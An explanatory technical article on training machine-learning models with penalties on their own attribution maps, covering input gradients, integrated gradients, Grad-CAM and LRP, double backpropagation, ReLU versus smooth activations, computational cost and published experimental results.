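# Differentiable and non-differentiable attribution methods: which explanations can serve as training targets

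## What does it mean to train a model on its own explanations?

An attribution method explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. These parts, called features, are pixels or patches in an image classifier, words or fragments of words in a language model, and table columns in a model of hospital records. In the notation of *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, a model $f$ turns an input $x$ with $d$ features into a number, and the method returns a vector $\phi(f, x)$ of $d$ scores that divides the credit or blame for that number among the features. If the model chooses between several classes, the number is the score of one class, so a photograph has one set of attribution scores for "dog" and another for "lighthouse". The attribution scores for one input make up an attribution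 map, which for images is usually shown as a heatmap.

Most people use attribution maps to inspect a finished model. A smaller line of research uses them in training, penalising a model for an undesirable map as well as for a wrong answer, because a model can predict well for a bad reason. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, a master's thesis at Harvard, retells a well-known case from medicine. A rule-based system learned from hospital data that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. But using the rule to decide who needs care would have endangered the patients most at risk. An attribution map can reveal that a model relies on the asthma column, and a penalty on the map is meant to remove that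 reliance. Ross calls this approach explanation regularisation; it is also called explanation-guided learning or attribution priors.

### Three families of attribution methods

Most of the dozens of attribution methods belong to one of three families. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) applied a method from each family to VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, using the same photographs. One photograph shows a Greater Swiss Mountain dog, and the model recognised the breed correctly.

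Perturbation-based methods alter the input and measure how the output changes. The simplest is occlusion, which covers a square of the photograph, runs the model again, and records how far the score for the breed falls. If $f(x)$ is the breed's score on the original image, the value of square $i$ is $f(x)$ minus $f$ of the image with square $i$ covered. The dog's head therefore receives a high value if hiding it makes the score drop sharply. Samek and colleagues used squares of 32 by 32 pixels and moved them 16 pixels at a time. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods of the same family, cover many combinations of regions and fit a simple linear model to the results.

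Gradient-based methods compute scores from derivatives. The simplest is the input gradient, the derivative of the breed's score with respect to each pixel, which measures how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. For the dog photograph, the reviewers chose integrated gradients, which adds up these derivatives along a path from a nearly blank image to the real one, then multiplies each pixel's sum by how much that pixel changed along the path. Grad-CAM, also gradient-based, takes derivatives with respect to a late inner layer of the network, which produces a coarse map of regions.

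Propagation-rule methods pass the output score backwards through the network. In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), each neuron divides the relevance it receives among the neurons that feed into it, roughly in proportion to their contributions, until the relevance reaches the pixels. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for some leakage through bias terms.

Occlusion, integrated gradients and LRP produce quite different maps of the same photograph. Occlusion marks broad regions. Integrated gradients marks scattered single pixels, some as evidence for the breed and some against it, while LRP highlights whole features, such as an outline, with few negative scores. The methods differ even more in speed, which matters when training needs a new map at every step. On VGG-16, Samek and colleagues obtained 2.4 explanations per second from occlusion, 5.8 from integrated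 gradients and 204 from LRP.

The families of attribution methods overlap. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) notes that the rules of LRP can be rewritten as gradient computations in certain architectures, and *Interpreto* (2025), which presents a software library for explaining language models, describes gradients as the limit of ever smaller perturbations. In practice, the methods still produce different maps. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the features. Anyone who trains a model to have a good map therefore has to choose which method will produce that map.

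### The training objective

Training adjusts a model's weights so as to make a number, the loss, as small as possible. To train on explanations, one adds a second term to that loss:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,\,y)} \Big[\, L_{\text{task}}\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \lambda\, D\big(E(f_\theta, x),\ \text{target}\big) \Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and the sum runs over the training examples, each an input $x$ with its correct label $y$. The task loss $L_{\text{task}}$ is large when the prediction $f_\theta(x)$ is wrong. In classification it is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. The attribution method $E$ takes the model and an input and returns a map. The target is the desired map, and $D$ measures how far the returned map is from it, for example by summing the squared differences over all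 pixels. The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily a bad map is penalized relative to a wrong answer, and setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training.

The second term is the explanation loss. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) give the objective in essentially this form in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. In *Going Beyond XAI*, the main survey of the field, Gao, Gu and colleagues (2024) split the explanation loss into one part for explicit targets and another for general properties of the map. The objective also applies beyond images. In *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025), the model is a compact language model, $E$ is integrated gradients with one score per word, and the target is a set of word scores from outside the model.

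### What the map is compared with

Many targets come from people. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) trains medical image classifiers with boxes that mark the abnormalities. For each abnormality, the procedure projects only that abnormality's boxes onto the coarse grid of the Grad-CAM map, then sets the cells inside any of them to one and the rest to zero. The loss does not require the map to fill the box, because a box also contains healthy tissue and a model trained to fill it would learn to spread its evidence over that tissue. A human target is meant to steer the model towards the evidence an expert would use and away from accidental cues. Human targets are expensive and noisy. Gao and colleagues point out that annotators miss important features and include irrelevant ones.

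Sometimes nobody can say which pixels should matter, yet there is a reasonable belief about what a good map looks like in general. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, wrote several such beliefs as penalties. For images they assumed that neighbouring pixels should have similar scores, and penalised

$$\sum_{i,j} |\phi_{i+1,j} - \phi_{i,j}| + |\phi_{i,j+1} - \phi_{i,j}|,$$

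where $\phi_{i,j}$ is the score of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$. No stored map appears here, so $D$ depends on the model's map alone. For gene data they asked that related genes receive similar scores, and for patient records that a few features carry most of the total. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the smoothness penalty more than doubled accuracy under heavy image noise. It also lowered accuracy on clean test images from 93% to 85%, though a weaker penalty cost less and still brought a modest gain.

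A target can also be the attribution map of another model, usually a larger or earlier version of the one in training, with the aim of preserving that map. Park, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, shrank a network from 15.2 million weights to 0.29 million by distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Among the images each network classified correctly, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map lay inside the outline of the object for 80.2% in the large network and 67.3% in the small one. Czufarow and Babin (2026), in *Transferring Visual Explanations*, found a milder version of this problem when they distilled a 152-layer network into a 34-layer one under five settings. Distillation could preserve the coarse location of the evidence, but in all five settings the fine-grained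 attribution was worse than in a small network trained without distillation.

Park and colleagues use the large network's map in place of human-drawn outlines, which are scarce. A computer can produce such a map for any image, but the map also reflects the large network's mistakes. If it is based on an accidental cue, training on it will pass that cue on to the new model.

### The 2017 experiment

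The modern form of the idea goes back to Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. They had forerunners. Drucker and Le Cun showed in 1992 that a penalty on the size of all input gradients can improve a network's performance on new data, and several groups had built human-marked evidence into particular kinds of text classifier. What was new was a penalty on the explanation itself, feature by feature, for any differentiable model. The term they added to the loss was

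$$\lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d} \Big( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_{k} \log \hat{y}_{nk} \Big)^2 .$$

The index $n$ runs over the examples, $d$ over the features and $k$ over the classes, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to class $k$ for example $n$. The annotation $A_{nd}$ is 1 where a person has marked feature $d$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. In the general objective, $E$ is the input gradient and the target is zero at the marked features, with no constraint on the others. Ross and colleagues considered instead making gradients large at relevant features, but rejected this because even an important feature may properly have a small gradient far from the boundary between two classes, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be.

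One of their tests used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They added a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels to a randomly chosen corner of every image. In the training images, the shade of the square corresponded to the digit, from white for 0 to nearly black for 9. In the test images, the shade was random. A small network with two hidden layers scored 99.6% on the training images but only 55% on the test images. The same network reached 96% on the test set when there were no squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant and added the penalty, test accuracy returned to about 96%.

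They gave several reasons for preferring input gradients to LIME, then the best-known explanation method. The first was speed, since explaining one digit on a laptop took 1.54 seconds with LIME and 0.000045 seconds with an input gradient. They had not tuned the code and offered the timings only as a rough guide, but at those speeds, explaining each of MNIST's 60,000 training images once would take about 26 hours with LIME and under three seconds with gradients, and training goes through the images many times. LIME also requires someone to decide how to alter the inputs, and that choice differs between images, text and tables. On long documents, its fixed number of random samples may never mask some of the words. Finally, the gradient penalty is differentiable with respect to the weights, so it fits into ordinary training.

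The result with the grey squares is a poor guide to what to expect today. Erion and colleagues had already objected that an important feature can have a gradient of zero where the model's response has levelled off, and that people often cannot sort features into relevant and irrelevant. Dembinsky and colleagues recently added corner patches, telltale backgrounds and colour casts to images and trained two larger kinds of network on them. Penalties on the attribution map raised accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points on average, while methods that used the same human masks to alter the training images raised it by up to 4.8 points.

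Interest in the approach has spread beyond image classification. In a roundup on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems pursue their intended goals, Quintin observed that many alignment proposals use interpretability tools to steer training at some step. In this view, input maps may well be too crude for that purpose, but they are worth studying because researchers can already run the experiments.

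### Two derivatives

The word "gradient" has two meanings in this subject, and mixing them up causes much confusion. A model with two features, $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and weights $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -1$ outputs 5 for the input $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 1$.

The derivative with respect to the input measures how the output changes when a feature changes and the weights stay fixed. For $x_1$ it equals $w_1$, which is 2, and an input-gradient map would show this value for the feature. The derivative with respect to the weights measures how the output changes when a weight changes and the input stays fixed. For $w_1$ it equals $x_1$, which is 3. Training uses derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, whether or not anyone asks the model for an explanation.

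An explanation loss on a gradient map combines the two. Suppose $x_1$ is irrelevant and the loss penalises the square of its score, $w_1^2$. The derivative of that penalty with respect to $w_1$ is $2w_1 = 4$, so a training step lowers $w_1$ and makes the model depend less on $x_1$. In a deep network, the score is a much more complicated function of the weights, and differentiating it a second time is called double backpropagation.

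The label "gradient-based" refers only to the derivative with respect to the input. Occlusion never computes that derivative, but its scores may still have a derivative with respect to the weights. Papers tend to overlook this difference. Gao and colleagues write that $E$ is typically an existing differentiable method, Dembinsky and colleagues explain this preference by the need to optimise the explanation loss, and Park and colleagues offer their procedure for any attribution method that is differentiable from end to end. In practice, researchers have mostly used input gradients and Grad-CAM, although the people who later read a model's explanations may well use occlusion, SHAP or LRP. Park and colleagues found that their training only partly preserved the maps of methods they had not trained on, and left full preservation to future work. We therefore need to find out which attribution methods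 can serve as $E$, and whether training a model on one method's maps also changes or preserves the maps that other methods produce.

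## Why must the training loss differentiate the explanation?

Training changes the weights $\theta$ in many small steps. If $L$ is the whole loss, including the explanation loss, one step of gradient descent is

$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta - \eta\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta},$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ is a small number that sets the length of the step. The explanation loss can therefore move the weights only through its own derivative with respect to them.

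### The weight update

Suppose the explanation loss is the squared distance between the model's attribution map $E$ and a target map $t$, summed over the features. For a single weight $\theta_j$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_j} \sum_i (E_i - t_i)^2 \;=\; \sum_i 2\,(E_i - t_i)\,\frac{\partial E_i}{\partial \theta_j}.$$

The factor $2(E_i - t_i)$ measures how far the score of feature $i$ is from its target, and in which direction. It can be computed as soon as the map is available. The factor $\partial E_i / \partial \theta_j$ measures how that score would change with a small change in the weight $\theta_j$. If this second factor is zero for every feature and weight, the explanation loss can still be computed and plotted during training, but the weights change exactly as they would with $\lambda = 0$.

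One could estimate the missing factor by changing one weight slightly, recomputing the map, and repeating this for every other weight. The network that Park and colleagues compressed has 15.2 million weights, so this would take 15.2 million extra maps per training step. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing derivatives in a network, computes the whole sum for all weights with a few extra passes through the network. It doesn't need to compute the derivative of every score with respect to every weight separately, because the loss combines the scores into a single number.

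### The target needs no derivative

The update contains the target $t_i$ but not its derivative, because the target does not change when the weights change and training treats it as a constant. Only the model's own map has to be differentiable, so the target can come from a person, another model, or a non-differentiable program.

*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* trains RoBERTa-Base to classify short requests by what the user wants. The training loss differentiates the model's integrated-gradients map and compares it with a target that combines three sets of word scores. The first set comes from using LIME to explain Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much larger language model whose weights stay frozen. The second comes from a new method, class-aware attribution prior (CAP), which explains the same large model but includes the task instructions and the list of possible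 labels in its prompt. CAP masks random groups of words, records the probability of the correct label for each masked version, and fits a linear model with one coefficient per word to a transformed version of those probabilities. The third set is integrated gradients from a copy of RoBERTa that had already been trained on the task in the ordinary way. The target score for each word is the mean or maximum of its three scores. Because these target scores are fixed during training, the loss doesn't need to differentiate Llama, the random masks or the linear fit.

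LIME scores work as a target even on their own. On Banking77, a collection of bank customers' messages in 77 classes, training on them raised accuracy from 74.0% to 78.5% when the model had only five training examples per class. With the full training set, accuracy rose only from 92.6% to 92.8%, but on messages containing misleading keywords it rose from 70.3% to 75.9%. The combined target reached 85.0% on those messages. This comparison probably overstates the combined target's advantage, because the researchers had used CAP to choose the misleading keywords.

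A target can even contain an operation that would stop all learning if it were part of the model's own map. Ross trained one network and marked every feature whose input gradient was at least some fraction of the largest, often 67%. Ross then trained a second network with a penalty on its gradients for the marked features. Each mark is either 0 or 1, so its derivative with respect to the weights is zero almost everywhere. The second network could still learn because the marks were used only in its target. On the digits with the grey corner squares, one round of marking restored normal test accuracy, although no person had marked the squares as irrelevant.

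Some targets depend on weights that are still changing, for example when a larger network trains alongside the smaller one that imitates it. Researchers then apply a stop-gradient, an instruction to the software to treat the target as a constant. Without it, training could reduce the distance between the map and the target by moving the target towards the map.

### Double backpropagation

In backpropagation, the forward pass computes each layer's output from the layer before it, and the backward pass applies the chain rule from the last layer to the first. Continuing the backward pass to the input gives the input gradient. The weights affect this gradient both by helping to determine each layer's output in the forward pass and by acting as multipliers in the backward pass. An explanation loss on the input gradient therefore has to be differentiated through both passes, which requires double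 backpropagation. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, describes this as ordinary backpropagation through a network twice as deep, made by attaching the backward pass to the end of the forward pass.

A network with a single hidden unit is enough to show the steps:

$$f(x) = v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx + b), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a common activation function, the function that a unit applies to its weighted input. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the unit is either on or off. The unit's bias, $b$, shifts the point where it switches on. Let $v = 2$, $w = 3$, $b = -1$ and $x = 1$, and let the explanation loss be the square of the input gradient, so the target gradient is zero.

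1. Forward pass. The unit's input is $z = 3 \cdot 1 - 1 = 2$. This is positive, so the unit is on, and the output is $f = 2 \cdot 2 = 4$.
2. Backward pass to the input. The derivative of $f$ with respect to the unit's output is $v = 2$. ReLU has a slope of 1 at $z = 2$, so the derivative with respect to $z$ is also 2. Multiplying by $w = 3$ gives an input gradient of 6, and the penalty is 36.
3. Back through the backward pass. The derivative of $6^2$ with respect to 6 is 12. The backward pass obtained the 6 as $w$ times 2, so the derivative for $w$ is $12 \cdot 2 = 24$. It obtained that 2 as $v$ times a slope of 1, so the derivative for $v$ is $12 \cdot 3 \cdot 1 = 36$.
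4. Back through the forward pass. The slope of ReLU depends on $z$, and $z$ depends on $w$ and $b$. But the slope stays at 1 when $z$ changes slightly, so this pass adds nothing to the derivative for $w$ and leaves the derivative for $b$ at 0.

While the unit is on, the input gradient is $vw$ and the penalty is $v^2w^2$. The penalty's derivatives are $2v^2w = 24$ with respect to $w$ and $2vw^2 = 36$ with respect to $v$, and it does not depend on $b$. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step reduces $w$ to 2.76 and $v$ to 1.64. The input gradient falls from 6 to about 4.5, and the penalty from 36 to about 20.5.

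### The objection to ReLU networks

A ReLU network can be trained on its gradient maps, as the falling penalty in the example shows. Training uses the derivative of the map with respect to the weights. People often claim that such training is impossible because the network's second derivatives are zero. This claim probably grew out of a correct statement about derivatives with respect to the input. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) notes that a ReLU network's second partial derivatives with respect to the input are zero. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) ran into the same problem while altering images to change a finished network's attribution map but not its output. That search kept the weights fixed and varied the image, so it needed the derivative of the map with respect to the input.

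Training holds the image fixed and varies the weights. In the example, the derivatives of the input gradient $vw$ are

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x^2} = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x\,\partial w} = v = 2, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x\,\partial v} = w = 3, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x\,\partial b} = 0.$$

The weight update uses the mixed derivatives, which are not zero for $w$ and $v$. Etmann shows that this also holds for deep ReLU networks. As long as no unit switches on or off, the input gradient depends linearly on the weights of any one layer and does not depend on the biases.

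Experiments support this. The small network that Ross and colleagues trained not to rely on grey squares had ReLU units in both hidden layers. They also trained this kind of network on tiny coloured images that it could classify using either the four corner pixels or three pixels in the top row. Ordinary training always led to the corner rule, but with a penalty on the gradients for the corner pixels, the network learned the top-row rule instead.

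Still, the derivative misses the sudden drop in the penalty when the unit switches off. In the example, this happens if $b$ falls below $-3$. The input gradient is then zero, and so is the penalty. As a function of $b$, the penalty is 36 above $-3$ and 0 below it. Lowering the bias far enough would remove the penalty completely, but gradient descent receives no signal to do so, because the slope is zero everywhere except at $-3$, where it does not exist. The derivative with respect to $w$ correctly describes the smooth fall of the penalty as $w$ shrinks, but it also misses the sudden drop at $w = 1$, where the unit switches off.

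The biases receive no signal only if the map explains a raw class score. If the penalty applies to the gradient of a probability or of the task loss, as in the 2017 experiment with grey squares, the biases can affect that gradient through the final step that turns scores into probabilities.

Etmann argues that the jumps matter less in practice than in theory. Training averages the loss over a batch of examples, and the jumps occur in slightly different places for each example, so the average looks almost smooth. Etmann showed this for a network with 13 hidden units and batches of 256 points. But if the derivative with respect to a bias is zero for every example, it is also zero for the batch, even where the averaged penalty clearly changes with that bias.

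### Smooth activation functions

One remedy is to replace ReLU with a function that bends gradually. The usual choice in work on explanations is softplus,

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right),$$

which comes closer to ReLU as $\beta$ grows. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, give the bounds that matter here: its slope never exceeds 1, and its second derivative never exceeds $\beta/4$. ReLU concentrates all its bending in one infinitely sharp spike at zero, which gradient descent almost never lands on. Softplus spreads the same bending over a range of inputs.

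With softplus and $\beta = 1$ in the one-unit network, the derivative of the penalty with respect to the bias is about 6.7 instead of 0, so a training step lowers $b$ and moves the unit towards switching off. With $\beta = 10$, the derivative is about 0.0000015, because the unit's input of 2 is far from the bend. A softplus that closely approximates ReLU therefore gives a useful gradient only near the bend.

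How much this matters depends on the strength of the penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, penalised the size of the loss gradient at every pixel to protect image classifiers against adversarial attacks, which are tiny deliberate changes to an image that cause a wrong answer. They took a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with ReLU units, and made versions with GELU and SiLU, two smooth alternatives. After brief fine-tuning, they trained each version with the same gradient penalty. For comparison, they also trained each one on attacked images, the usual defence, which does not differentiate an input gradient. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes.

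| Activation function | Gradient penalty: normal images | Gradient penalty: attacked images | Attack training: normal images | Attack training: attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

The choice of activation function hardly mattered with the usual defence, but the ReLU network collapsed with the gradient penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute this to the gaps in its derivatives, because a step along the computed derivative need not reduce the penalty where the input gradient jumps. The experiment does not separate the effect of the jumps from that of the missing boundary signal, but it does show that a weaker form of the objection to ReLU holds. Ross's gentler penalties on a few chosen features worked on small ReLU networks, whereas a strong penalty on every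 pixel can ruin a large one. Smooth networks also crashed in the same study when the learning rate was too high early in training.

The problem no longer arises for most recent models. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) introduced GELU, which can be viewed as a smoothed ReLU, and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes smooth activation functions as the norm in modern architectures. Older networks still in use, such as ResNets, have ReLU. Softplus can replace ReLU in a trained network without retraining, as *Explaining Explanations* does to compute second derivatives with respect to the input.

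Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a smooth network, a Swin Transformer image classifier, towards an actual target map. A simple filter found the edges in each photograph, and the loss was lower when the network's class-score gradients pointed in the same direction as this edge map. Accuracy on attacked images rose from 0% to 35.0%, while accuracy on normal images fell from 84.2% to 76.8%. They got no good results when they aligned the gradient of the task loss with the edges instead, so the choice of map inside the loss can matter even among closely related gradient maps.

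### The cost of the second derivative

Double backpropagation needs moderately more computation than ordinary training. Etmann counted the multiplications by a layer's weights, which are the most computationally demanding operations. A network with $L$ layers needs $2L - 1$ of them in ordinary training. With an explanation loss, it needs $4L - 1$ if the explanation map is the gradient of the task loss, because the two terms share some computation, and $5L - 2$ for other gradient maps. For 50 layers, the counts are 99, 199 and 248. A ReLU network trained on the gradient of a raw class score needs only $4L - 1$, because backpropagating through the forward pass would only produce zeros.

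Measured times are close to these counts. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, found that penalising the input gradients of small image classifiers slightly more than doubled the time per batch. Their training curves suggest that such networks may also need more batches to converge. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues (2024) timed a much larger model, the base-size Swin Transformer, on eight V100 graphics processors. A batch took 1.85 seconds with the gradient penalty and 0.75 seconds without it, a ratio of about 2.5. They count five passes through the network instead of two. Etmann's figure for this kind of penalty is closer to four passes, so their software may have repeated some work unnecessarily.

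These figures are for a map that needs only one gradient. Integrated gradients needs one for every point on its path, so if the loss differentiates all of them, computation grows with the number of points. Memory use also grows, because the software has to record the operations and intermediate results of any calculation it differentiates, and with an explanation loss that includes the backward pass.

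An explanation loss on a gradient map requires a second derivative, but this takes only one more backward pass because the loss reduces the whole map to one number before the second differentiation starts. Penalising the full curvature of a network with respect to its input takes far more computation. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that it requires one backpropagation per input pixel, and Ross notes that an ImageNet picture has more than 150,000 input values. Dombrowski and colleagues avoided the problem by multiplying the gradient by a random vector, which also gives a single number to differentiate.

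### Four conditions

An attribution method can supply the model's own map in an explanation loss if it meets four separate conditions.

1. The map must be a function of the weights. This sounds trivial, but Dombrowski and colleagues recall tests in which researchers altered a network's weights or training labels and found that some attractive maps were insensitive to the change. A loss on a map that ignores the weights cannot train them.
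2. The derivative of the map with respect to the weights must not be zero everywhere. Rankings and yes-or-no masks fail here, because they change only in jumps. There are ways around this. Ross describes a project by Wu and colleagues, who wanted a network that a shallow decision tree could imitate. The depth of a tree is a whole number with no usable derivative, so they trained a second network to predict the depth from the first network's weights, and differentiated the prediction.
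3. The software must be able to compute the derivative. In 2017, Ross and Doshi-Velez warned that not every framework supported second derivatives for every operation. An operation with a hand-written backward pass can still cause trouble if nobody has written the rule for differentiating that pass.
4. The computation must fit into the available time and memory. A method that runs the model hundreds of times per map may have a perfectly good derivative and still be too slow to use at every training step.

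"Non-differentiable" can refer to a failure of any of these conditions, but each failure has a different remedy. A zero derivative requires a different map or a smooth approximation, a gap in the software requires new code, and excessive computation requires fewer samples or more hardware.

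## Which attribution methods can be differentiated with respect to the weights?

Most attribution methods can supply the model's own map in an explanation loss, including several that researchers have called non-differentiable. Whether a given method can do so depends on the four conditions on weights, derivative, software and computing resources. In the formulas below, $f$ is the model's score for the explained class and $\phi_i$ is the attribution score of feature $i$.

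### Gradients and attention

The input gradient, $\phi_i = \partial f/\partial x_i$, meets all four conditions, except for the problems with biases and jumps in ReLU networks. Gradient times input uses $\phi_i = x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. Training holds the input fixed, so the derivative of this score with respect to the weights is that of the input gradient multiplied by $x_i$. A pixel with the value zero therefore scores zero whatever the weights are, and the explanation loss cannot change its score.

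SmoothGrad averages the input gradient over $N$ copies of the input with random noise $\xi_n$ added:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial f(x+\xi_n)}{\partial x_i}.$$

This has a usable derivative too, but every noisy copy needs its own double backpropagation.

Integrated gradients has the same problem on a larger scale. It compares the input $x$ with a reference input $x'$, often a black image:

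$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

Software approximates the integral with a sum of gradients, and the paper that introduced the method recommends using 20 to 300 of them. Erion and colleagues cite a case in which training on integrated gradients took up to 30 times as long as ordinary training, even though the loss was differentiated through only part of the network. Their alternative, expected gradients, averages over many references as well as over the path. Each training step randomly draws one reference from the training data and one point $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and uses the single term $(x_i - x'_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ at that point. One draw gives a very rough estimate of the map, but Erion and colleagues found it sufficient because the errors average out over many steps, though not completely. With a squared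 penalty, the expected loss exceeds the penalty on the true map by the variance of the draws, so training also pushes that variance down.

*Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) also avoids the sum, by using X-DNNs, modified networks for which a single backward pass gives integrated gradients exactly.

Grad-CAM works on the activations $A_{cp}$ of an inner layer, where $c$ is the channel and $p$ one of $P$ positions in the image:

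$$\phi_p = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c \alpha_c A_{cp}\Big), \qquad \alpha_c = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{cp}} .$$

Grad-CAM's channel weights $\alpha_c$ are themselves derivatives, so an explanation loss on its map needs second derivatives. Grad-CAM takes less compute than a pixel-level gradient because the backward pass only has to reach the inner layer. Its final ReLU is a drawback for training because it sets positions with a negative sum to zero, and small changes in the model's weights leave them there.

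Training on attention maps requires only first derivatives. In a transformer, each layer $l$ computes a matrix $A_l = \mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})$ that sets how much each word or image patch draws on every other, where $Q$ and $K$ are matrices of learned features and $d_k$ is their width. Attention rollout combines the layers by multiplying the matrices $\tfrac12(A_l + I)$, where the identity matrix $I$ represents the information that bypasses layer $l$. Both maps require little computation beyond the forward pass, but fast implementations of attention often don't store the matrices. The maps depend only on the weights before the last attention matrix, so a loss on them cannot train the final classification layer, and they are the same for every class.

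### Layer-wise relevance propagation

In the common $\varepsilon$ version of LRP, unit $j$ of one layer receives the relevance

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\,R_k ,$$

where $a_j$ is the unit's activation, $w_{jk}$ is its weight towards unit $k$ in the next layer, and $z_k$ is the total input of unit $k$, including its bias. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The formula contains only sums, products and quotients of weights and activations, which ordinary software can differentiate.

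Park and colleagues nevertheless call LRP non-differentiable, along with Excitation Backprop, a similar method that passes only positive contributions backwards. They give no reason. The 2015 paper that introduced LRP, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, points out that the method can be defined even for units whose activation functions are not differentiable. The label may come from this point, which is irrelevant to networks whose activation functions are differentiable.

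Later work settles the matter by experiment. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, trained image classifiers, which they named ISNets, with a penalty on LRP relevance in the background. In a follow-up, Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024), in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, also trained through the rule

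$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{(a_j w_{jk})^+}{\sum_i (a_i w_{ik})^+ + \varepsilon}\,R_k ,$$

where the plus sign turns negative numbers into zero. Apart from the small $\varepsilon$, this is the LRP variant that Park and colleagues had tested in their ReLU network and called non-differentiable. Excitation Backprop divides its scores in the same way in such a network and differs only in the value it starts from.

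The constant $\varepsilon$ also softens the jumps that trouble gradient penalties in ReLU networks. In the one-unit network $f(x) = v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx+b)$, let $z = wx + b$ and apply $\varepsilon$ at the hidden unit. While the unit is on, the relevance of $x$ is

$$R_x = \frac{wx}{z+\varepsilon}\cdot vz = vwx\cdot\frac{z}{z+\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$, this is gradient times input, which does not depend on the bias and drops suddenly to zero when the unit switches off. With a positive $\varepsilon$, the relevance falls continuously to zero as $z$ approaches zero, so its derivative with respect to the bias $b$ is nonzero. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the value in the ISNet, this derivative is large only near the switching point. If $v = 2$, $w = 3$ and $x = 1$, the derivative of $R_x$ is about 0.015 at $z = 2$ and 150 at $z = 0.01$.

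To compare LRP with other maps, Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli marked the class of each training image with a triangle, square or circle in the background. They then tested the networks on images in which the shapes indicated the wrong class. The table gives the average F1 score on those images, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1 that weighs all classes equally. The network was VGG-19 for the dog task and DenseNet121 for the other two.

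| Map in the loss | Dog breeds | Chest X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Input gradient | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| LRP | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The rows for LRP and gradient times input give the cleanest comparison, because the researchers changed only the map in the ISNet. The two maps performed equally well in the shallow network, but LRP did far better in the deep one. Bassi and colleagues attribute this gap to noise in the gradients of deep networks, which $\varepsilon$ suppresses in LRP. The input-gradient and Grad-CAM rows come from older training methods that use different loss functions, so those gaps do not isolate the effect of the map. The researchers also describe how a network trained with Grad-CAM can learn to produce a map with a clean background while the background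 still influences its output.

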